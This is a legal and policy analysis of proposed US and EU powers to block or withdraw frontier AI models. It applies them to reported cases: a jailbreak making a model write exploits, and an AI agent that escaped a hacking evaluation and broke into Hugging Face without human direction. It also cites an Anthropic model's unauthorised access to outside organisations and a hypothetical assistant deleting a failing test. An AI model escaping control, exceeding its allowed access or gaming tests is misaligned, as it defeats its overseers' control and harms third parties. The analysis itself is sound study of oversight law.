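The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue a provisional order after a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons, and an assessment using any relevant methods the secretary has published. If the secretary has published none, no assessment is required, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish any. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring a technical assessment for every final order.

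If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal rules on suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not. If the same meaning applied here, the secretary would need only a reasonable belief that a model creates a material risk of contributing to a disaster. Because each part of that test allows for doubt, an order could be upheld even if the disaster was quite unlikely.

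Officials would have a much harder task under Anthropic's draft. Hashim reports that a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

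Calvin's objection is partly right, because a judge can't decide whether a model threatens more than 50 people without considering what happens if it stays online. But after finding such a threat, the judge would turn to a list that covers only the downsides of acting. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite imbalance, because section 8 doesn't require the secretary to weigh a model's benefits against its risks before blocking it, although the act's private verifiers do weigh them.

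Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, officials must prove that a listed event has already happened. Deaths and financial losses leave evidence, so this is often easier than proving a forecast. But the listed events also include a model concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, which is much harder to prove. An investigator can find a deleted log, but researchers can't yet reliably determine a model's intentions.

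### The Fable jailbreak under each test

If, as David Sacks wrote, the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable, it would probably have justified a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, assuming Fable exceeded the compute threshold. A cyberattack can cause $1 billion of damage. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion worldwide, by the White House's estimate. Since the jailbreak already worked, the risk was present even if nobody had yet planned an attack.

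If the results were as minor as Anthropic maintained, nothing in them suggests a billion-dollar attack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have needed some evidence that a cleverer prompt could produce much more dangerous results, such as a second jailbreak that reached more serious flaws. The FRONTIER Act would also have required him to describe the circumstances that created the danger, and Anthropic could have responded.

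Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably have lost on the public evidence. A judge who owed the department no deference would have seen little sign of an imminent catastrophe and would have heard from the security researchers who wanted Fable back. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch targeted it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a test that the June order would have failed, but that doesn't make the test wrong.

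The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied, because Amazon's researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses and the bill's covered incidents exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". It is less clear whether the Act would have applied if a criminal had used the same prompt. Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Anthropic did not intend Fable to write exploits for criminals, and the bill distinguishes an operator from a user. On a literal reading, every successful jailbreak by a customer could therefore be a loss of control.

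The same words could cover ordinary failures. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program and the assistant deletes the test that the program was failing, it has pursued a passing score instead of a working program. The danger test itself would not stop the department from issuing an order over that deleted test, but the bill requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the department could hardly shut down the model.

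### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The models' actions in the July incident were much less disputed. An agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that the agent combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using an evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to an OpenAI post quoted by Roll Call.

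The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported that no person directed the escape or the attack. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections around its training and evaluations.

The FRONTIER Act's causes closely fit these facts, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. The bill also covers internal use, so it could apply to the unreleased model. But the reported event was a data breach, not a mass-casualty attack or a billion-dollar loss, so an order would have to be based on what the models might do next.

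The secretary could fairly argue that many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, so an agent that secretly altered popular files there might damage thousands of systems at once. A model that attacked one company by mistake could also attack a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could answer that the danger came from a badly isolated test, and that it was fixing the isolation. The sensible order would have banned such tests until the isolation improved, while letting ordinary customers keep using GPT-5.6 Sol.

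Even without an order, the bill would have required OpenAI to tell the government within 72 hours, because it counts losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not it causes harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the bill, points out that the government would therefore learn about incidents it could not act on. This is reasonable, because reporting a small escape takes little effort, and several reports together might provide enough evidence for an order when one alone would not.

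Anthropic's draft also lists cyberattacks and escapes from control. But Commerce would have struggled to prove that a billion-dollar harm was imminent once OpenAI had stopped the test and started repairs.

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the incident, even though it requires no minimum harm for a loss of control, because the attack grew out of a test and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. The department would argue that the testing ended when the models left the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this, since it requires such an environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably did not write the exception with this case in mind. They could fix the exception by limiting it to events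 that stay inside the test environment.

The bill grants a narrower power than its sponsors described. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced that the department could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text it could do so only after the system had been involved in an incident. Although the bill asks the department to consider requiring companies to have controls ready for a "credible risk" of an incident, the department could order companies to use those controls only after an incident.

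The American AI Security Act would probably not have prevented the attack. It requires an evaluation before release, but the more capable model escaped before OpenAI released it. According to Mills, the evaluation also concerns how people might misuse a model rather than whether the model might escape on its own.

### Whether a high bar acts too late

The usual objection to a demanding test is that the clearest evidence of a danger is often the disaster itself. This objection applies most strongly to the part of the AI Kill Switch Act that requires ten deaths. Anthropic's draft would allow earlier action, but a judge might want more evidence than anyone could gather before the first attack. Critics such as Hashim argue that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

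The Boeing 737 MAX shows how deadly waiting can be. After a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing repaired it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later.

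But the law had not set a high threshold. It lets the agency issue orders immediately when it decides that an emergency in air safety requires them. Officials could have grounded the aircraft in December and chose not to. Lowering the threshold for AI would let officials act early without requiring them to. It would also help officials who wanted to act for bad reasons, since judges rarely question how serious a security threat is.

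A better reply to the objection is to require less danger for orders that cost less. If suspending a model for everyone would prevent an attack costing $10 billion but cost the model's developer and users $500 million, then on these figures alone the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of the attack exceeds 5% (0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million). If closing one channel would prevent the same attack at a cost of $20 million, the chance need only exceed 0.2%. Officials will rarely know these probabilities accurately, but they can usually judge whether an order will cost closer to $20 million or $500 million.

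The FRONTIER Act applies the same danger test to both orders. The law on hazardous materials ties restrictions more closely to the danger, because it allows emergency restrictions "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". Congress could go further and require stronger evidence for a total suspension than for a short, limited order that does not affect most users.

The law should treat the publication of weights separately because officials can't reverse it, even if better evidence of danger arrives later. A short order based on a preliminary finding would delay publication by a few weeks and give testers time to find out whether the danger was real.

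## Who decides, for how long, and who can overturn the order

An official can misjudge or exaggerate a danger, however carefully Congress words the danger test. Procedural rules can limit the harm by requiring the official to give reasons, setting an end date for the order, and letting someone else overturn it. The American proposals differ most on whether a judge should rule before the order takes effect or only afterwards.

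### Order first or judge first

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can block a model before the developer has a chance to challenge the order in court. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement. No other department has to approve. Senate negotiators have been considering the same sequence, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they were debating whether the secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

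Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but Commerce would still have to make its own case in court.

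A licensing law can block a model without an order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, but the clauses examined here come from the version she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

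Older safety laws use both sequences. A mine inspector can order miners out on the spot, but the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge before it can stop dangerous work in a factory. The judge can grant a temporary order of up to five days without hearing the employer. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the company's proposal to this procedure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that such an order already means acting first and arguing later, and that the worst AI accidents could not be undone. If Anthropic's draft let a judge grant a temporary order within hours, the two sequences would differ much less in an emergency than the draft's critics fear.

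The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose officials warn about ten models, two of which are dangerous, and a judge who has heard both sides always decides correctly.

- If the judge must rule first and takes five days, the dangerous models stay online for a total of 2 × 5 = 10 days, and nobody blocks a harmless one.
- If officials block all ten at once and no judge can correct them for 45 days, the harmless models are unavailable for a total of 8 × 45 = 360 days.
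- If the judge can correct them after 14 days, that total falls to 8 × 14 = 112 days.

With the 45-day wait, blocking a model immediately is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous model online for a day does more than 36 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one for a day. With the 14-day wait, the threshold is about 11 times. A model that could help start an epidemic would easily exceed both thresholds, while one that finds minor software flaws would not reach even the lower one. But even for the first model, the need to block it immediately is not a reason to make the developer wait 45 days to go to court.

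### The FRONTIER Act on a calendar

The table applies the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives to an order served on June 12, 2026, the date of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It assumes both sides use all the time the bill gives them.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | June 15 | Four congressional committees must have a copy |
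| 10 | June 22 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | July 22 | Last day for the secretary to decide the case after the hearing |
| 45 | July 27 | The provisional order lapses, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order |
| 135 | October 25 | The final order lapses, unless the secretary renews it |
| 225 | January 23, 2027 | The first renewal lapses, and the secretary may renew again |

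The developer can speed this up a little by requesting a hearing on the first day. The secretary then has until day 30 to decide, and the provisional order ends no more than seven days later. The secretary or a hearing officer whom the secretary chooses conducts the hearing, so the developer gets a chance to correct mistakes but not an independent judge. The deadline has some force because, once the developer has requested a hearing, the secretary cannot issue a final order without deciding the case. If the secretary delays too long, the provisional order ends with no final order to replace it.

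Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. The secretary has 45 days to issue a final order or let the ban lapse, and could keep a model off the market for that long without facing ordinary judicial review. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If they had been a provisional order, they would have ended before ordinary review could begin.

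The secretary could not issue a second provisional order against similar activity unless the circumstances were materially different. This limit is rather weak for AI models, because researchers keep finding new jailbreaks and each one might count as a new circumstance.

Once the developer sues over a final order, the court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic 22 days after the formal letters arrived, which is quick for a complicated case. If a final order came on day 45 and a judge ruled 22 days later, the model would already have been unavailable for 67 days.

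Pesticide law lets manufacturers go to court sooner. They can challenge an emergency suspension in a district court immediately, before the Environmental Protection Agency holds its own hearing. Dow Chemical did so in 1979, after the agency suspended several uses of the herbicide 2,4,5-T. About six weeks after the suspension, the judge let it stand, though he said he would not have ordered it himself on that evidence. Immediate access to a court therefore does not guarantee a quick or favourable ruling, but in this case it forced the agency to defend its reasons while the suspension was still in force.

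### What each safeguard does against misuse

The written finding in a final order matters most once a case reaches court. Judges normally consider only the reasons an agency gave at the time, so if a secretary blocked a model out of spite, government lawyers could not supply a technical justification later. Judges also sometimes reject a stated reason because it is false. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed it was contrived.

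Anthropic might have had some evidence of this kind in June. Rozenshtein noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A judge could have asked Commerce to explain why it treated similar models differently, though this evidence does not prove that it acted out of hostility.

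A court could set aside a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or unlawful. The judge checks whether the secretary considered the important evidence and gave an explanation that fits it, not whether the secretary was right. A judge would overturn an order that ignored a working repair, but probably not one based on a poor guess with a careful explanation. Judges interpret statutes for themselves, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), so a developer could still dispute whether its model counts as a frontier model. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would also decide the facts afresh.

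The bill's standard for pausing an order weakens this review further. Courts can ordinarily pause an order early in a case if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The bill lets the court pause a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. Read literally, this requires a judge who thinks the developer will probably win to leave the order in force until the judge is sure. Since a final order lasts only 90 days, a developer could win after most of the damage was done.

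The secretary has to justify the order at the department's own hearing and give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". This requirement has no exception for classified material, though the bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex in reports to Congress. If Congress kept this wording, developers could respond to classified evidence, which matters most in security cases. The government would probably resist disclosing it, or offer to show it only to people with security clearances.

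Every order must also state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice", and when he withdrew the requirement he cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future model releases. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed, so a secretary could not lawfully keep a repaired model offline to obtain promises about a different one. The secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days, although the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. A developer with a finished repair could therefore get an answer sooner than through the hearing.

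Reports to Congress would help reveal a pattern, such as a series of orders against one company. The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the committees might be the only outsiders who see a short ban, unless the developer publishes the order. The committees could not cancel the ban. Since INS v. Chadha (1983), Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

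A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face ten years in prison. A developer also could not dispute the validity of a final order when the government sued to enforce it, so it would have to obey first and bring its own case. These rules protect the public from developers who defy orders, but Section 8 contains no penalty for officials who issue orders in bad faith and no compensation for businesses harmed by unlawful orders.

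### Whether officials could act under another law

To prevent officials from avoiding these safeguards by sending another export letter, the FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would cover an export-licence requirement, even though Anthropic itself switched the models off in June. A developer could challenge such an action in court immediately, which it could not do with a provisional order.

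But the clause applies only when officials act on that ground. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would end up with foreign military intelligence. An intelligence agency that used a model to sort intercepted messages could seriously harm American interests without killing anyone or damaging property. That danger is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so Commerce could argue that its export powers still applied.

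The developer could rely on the words "in whole or in substantial part". David Sacks had publicly defended the June order by saying the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable. If fear of a major cyberattack was a substantial part of the government's reason, the letter would be invalid even if it also cited foreign intelligence. But the developer would need evidence of the government's reason, and officials who knew about the clause would be careful about what they wrote down.

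There is another gap, which the drafters probably did not intend. If an official thinks a model might help cause $500 million of damage, that is not a catastrophic risk, because the threshold is $1 billion. The clause does not stop the official from using any other law that fits, so an official who alleges a smaller danger avoids every safeguard in section 8.

The clause also lets only developers sue over a forbidden action. Legion LegalTech, which went to court in June, was one of Anthropic's customers. It could still try an ordinary suit against the agency, but the bill gives it no special right to sue.

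The bar in Anthropic's draft is apparently not limited to one ground. According to Bot Mutiny, it would prevent any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from halting work on a model, its release or its use inside the company. But it may cover fewer kinds of action, because a licence requirement does not suspend anything on its face. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Cimino wrote that the draft "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national-security authorities. If that is right, the draft would not have stopped the June letter. If the bar does cover licence requirements that shut a model down, Cimino's description understates the draft's effect.

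Hashim reported that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks this would make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Cimino has since said that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.

Congress could close most of these gaps by defining the exclusive power by an order's effect. Any federal order that cuts off general access to a model because of its abilities would then have to follow section 8, whatever reason officials gave. Congress would need to list exceptions, such as sanctions on a particular buyer or controls on sending weights abroad. A president might still claim constitutional authority to ignore the clause, much as Attorney General Pam Bondi did with the TikTok law. But since Youngstown Sheet & Tube v.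 Sawyer (1952), courts have treated such claims as weakest when Congress has forbidden the action.

### Constitutional objections

In 2024 Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called a model bill from the Center for AI Policy an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, dismissed this as a predictable reaction from Cato and asked for better-calibrated warnings. The objection deserves more attention than Mowshowitz gave it, though it is much stronger against some kinds of order than others.

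**Free speech.** A prior restraint stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful, and American courts rarely allow one. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether it also protects a model's weights or answers is unsettled. If it does, it matters who has to go to court. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to a judge promptly and prove its case, and allowed a ban before then only for a short, fixed period. Anthropic's draft broadly follows this model. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves it to the developer to sue, and the developer may have to wait 45 days first.

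The government would argue that it is restricting what a model does, such as breaking into computers, not the ideas it expresses. Courts are more lenient when a law affects speech only incidentally, and in Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) the Supreme Court did not require the Freedman procedure for park permits that did not depend on a speaker's message. This is a good argument for restricting an AI agent that carries out attacks, but a weaker one for restricting a model that explains how to make a pathogen. It is weaker still when the order stops a researcher from publishing weights alongside a paper about them.

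A developer might also claim that the secretary blocked its model to punish it for something it said, as Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. During a provisional order, the bill still lets courts hear claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. A retaliation claim challenges one order rather than the section, so the government could argue that it has to wait. The developer might well win this argument, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress was explicit, as the Supreme Court held in Webster v. Doe (1988), but arguing it would take time. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding claims about individual orders to the exception.

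**Due process.** The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but officials may act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but found the later procedure inadequate, because the trainer could serve the whole suspension before officials decided whether he deserved it. An 18-day ban has the same defect if the decision isn't due until 30 days after the request.

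The government has a much stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in clean horse racing. It could also cite FDIC v. Mallen (1988), in which the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found reason to suspect him. A licensed verifier's warning might provide similar support for an order against an AI model. A provisional order based only on the secretary's preliminary view would lack that independent support.

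A law is too vague if people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Nobody faces a penalty under section 8 until the secretary has served an order describing the restrictions, so developers would usually have fair warning. Officials' discretion is the more serious problem, since the bill never defines "cyber weapon" or specifies how likely a "material" risk must be. Still, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion give a court something to apply. A Senate bill that let officials block "unsafe" models without defining the word would be much easier to challenge as vague.

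**Delegation.** Congress can leave decisions to officials only if it gives them an "intelligible principle". The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute under this rule since 1935, and it upheld a broad delegation in FCC v. Consumers' Research in 2025. The Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the public interest, so a statute that lists the grounds for blocking and sets minimum levels of harm should pass easily. An explicit blocking statute would also clearly grant the power to block, which would avoid the problem that defeated President Trump's emergency tariffs.

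### Political misuse and delay

Rozenshtein pointed out that Dario Amodei had asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in an essay published days before the June letter. The concern therefore predates Anthropic's loss of access to its own models, although the company was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic benefits if the power is hard to use against it. Cimino acknowledged that the bar can't be so high that officials never use the power when they need it.

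Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected in June that there were no rules for switching a model off. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he complained that the government had published no threshold or technical finding, and that there was no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. He accepted that the models' abilities were real. Mozilla had a stake because its Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs that an earlier version of Mythos found. The FRONTIER Act would provide most of the safeguards he wanted for a final order, but far fewer for a ban that ended within a few weeks.

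Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, under the administration's published policy, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval. A statute with a public procedure would reduce this kind of surprise, but it might not stop officials from using the power as a threat. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties begin when the secretary issues an order, so a secretary who privately warned a developer and obtained a concession before an order was necessary would have nothing to report. The formal notice that normally precedes a provisional order gives the secretary an opportunity to do this. Congress could require the secretary to report every such notice and whatever the developer agreed to do in response.

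People who worry more about delay tend to favour stronger regulation in general. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the potential for abuse seriously, "especially abuse of threats", but accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first. He also points out that the government's only source of information about what happens inside a laboratory may be an evaluator the laboratory chose. Evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, Commerce might go to court with weak evidence, and having to persuade a judge first would then make it even harder to stop a dangerous model in time.

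Mowshowitz wants a formal power to take a model down first, which the developer could then challenge quickly in court. The FRONTIER Act provides the power but not the quick challenge. Congress could let the secretary block a model immediately and have the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. A judge with two weeks to study difficult technical evidence would probably extend most orders, so the rule would not stop every mistake. But it would have required Commerce to justify its June order to a judge by June 26, the day Lutnick let more than 100 institutions back into Mythos.

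## Blocking powers in European law

The European Union already has a blocking power of the kind Congress is debating. It comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI mainly as a product on the EU's single market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to take a general-purpose model off that market without declaring an emergency or identifying a foreign enemy. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay obligations and ease them for some businesses (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), but it did not change the articles on classifying and withdrawing models.

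### The "systemic risk" class

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official edition, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard changes as models improve, like "state-of-the-art" in the White House framework, so a developer would find it hard to apply alone.

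A compute threshold makes it easier to predict which models fall into the class. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. According to the Act's preamble, the count includes operations used to generate synthetic training data, which settles a question that the FRONTIER Act leaves open.

The compute figure is only a presumption, so the Commission can also designate more efficient models individually. The presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek V3, which needed far less compute, though the Commission could still designate V3. The criteria for doing so, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The European Commission has explained that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

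Popularity is a poor sign of danger, though. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and a customer-service model with no hacking ability could reach that number. The definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives such a model some protection, because the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition is otherwise very broad. It includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

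Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can raise or lower it, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold.

### How a company can contest its classification

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will meet it. The notice may therefore be due before training ends. In it, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this from what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, the developer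 of a huge translation model could submit tests showing that its model is far behind the leading models at programming and biology.

If the Commission designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to the provider of a model, such as Grok 3, that was classified as posing systemic risk through the compute presumption and has since been surpassed by smaller models. The provider could point this out informally, and the Commission has to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, but the article sets no procedure or deadline for removing a model.

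A mistaken classification leaves a model on the market, but the provider has to pay to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The Commission's guidelines also limit who counts as a provider. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A graduate student who fine-tunes the published weights will use far less, and so avoids duties meant for large companies. Someone who uses the same small amount of compute to train away the model's refusals also avoids those duties.

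### When the Commission can withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request to a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU. It may ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Or it may ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

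The last request is the most severe and has the fewest conditions. Read literally and on its own, that clause does not require a systemic risk, an evaluation or a breach of the Act. It would let the Commission withdraw a small, harmless model because its developer had forgotten to publish a summary of its training data.

The preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), supports a narrower reading, because it presents withdrawal as a way to enforce the Act's obligations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also treats withdrawal as the extreme response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk. EU law adds a general principle of proportionality. In Fedesa (1990), the Court of Justice held that an authority with several suitable measures must choose the least onerous. The Commission would therefore have to ask for the missing summary before it withdrew the model.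 The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent rule. EU legislators could remove the doubt about withdrawals by applying the "serious and substantiated concern" test to them too.

A company that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

An order to restrict a model applies to its commercial supply on the EU market, under the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, so the developer could keep serving customers in Canada. A developer that offers only remote access can comply by blocking European accounts and internet addresses, which is much easier than checking every user's nationality.

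Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This gives officials some room to bargain, as Commerce did with Anthropic in June. But the promises must concern measures against a systemic risk, so the Commission could not use this clause to demand an unrelated concession.

### Hearings, urgent orders and the courts

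Providers have the procedural rights set out in an older EU regulation on product inspections. The Commission must give its exact reasons and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

In July 2026 the Commission gave itself a more specific emergency power in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the initial evidence points to a breach.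 The regulation sets no time limit on this measure, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 45 days.

The need for an infringement limits the Commission, because a developer may follow every rule and still discover that its model is dangerous. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93.

A company could also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this emergency power. The regulation is based on provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Under EU law, the Commission can use such provisions to fill in details but not to add essential elements, and a power to ban a product looks fairly essential. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already allows withdrawals and that the regulation only provides for urgent cases. That answer is weaker if Article 93 requires more than a first impression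 of a breach.

Companies get better protection when the Commission proposes a fine. They have at least 21 days to reply, and their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file without redactions. The regulation does not give these rights to a company facing only a withdrawal, even though losing the European market could cost it more than a fine.

A provider has two months to challenge an order in the EU's General Court, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Customers would find it much harder to sue, because they must normally show that the order concerns them directly and individually. The order stays in force unless a judge suspends it, which EU judges rarely do for purely financial loss.

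Pfizer v Council (2002) shows how such a case might go. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave animals to speed their growth, because bacteria might become resistant to related human medicines. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court's president refused to suspend the ban in 1999, and the court upheld it in 2002. The judges held that authorities could act before the harm was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. If the Commission blocked an AI model after a serious evaluation, the court would probably defer to its conclusion, even if that conclusion was debatable.

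### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent the first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

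On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with particular incidents. By early December, the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall.

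The first hard case concerns models that escape during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face intrusion and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers told reporters that the Act did not apply to such testing because of its research exemption.

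The lawyers have a good textual argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, leaves out models that companies use for research or development before placing them on the market. This exclusion seems to cover the more capable of the two OpenAI models involved. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a better target if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, because the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks from the models' development as well as their sale.

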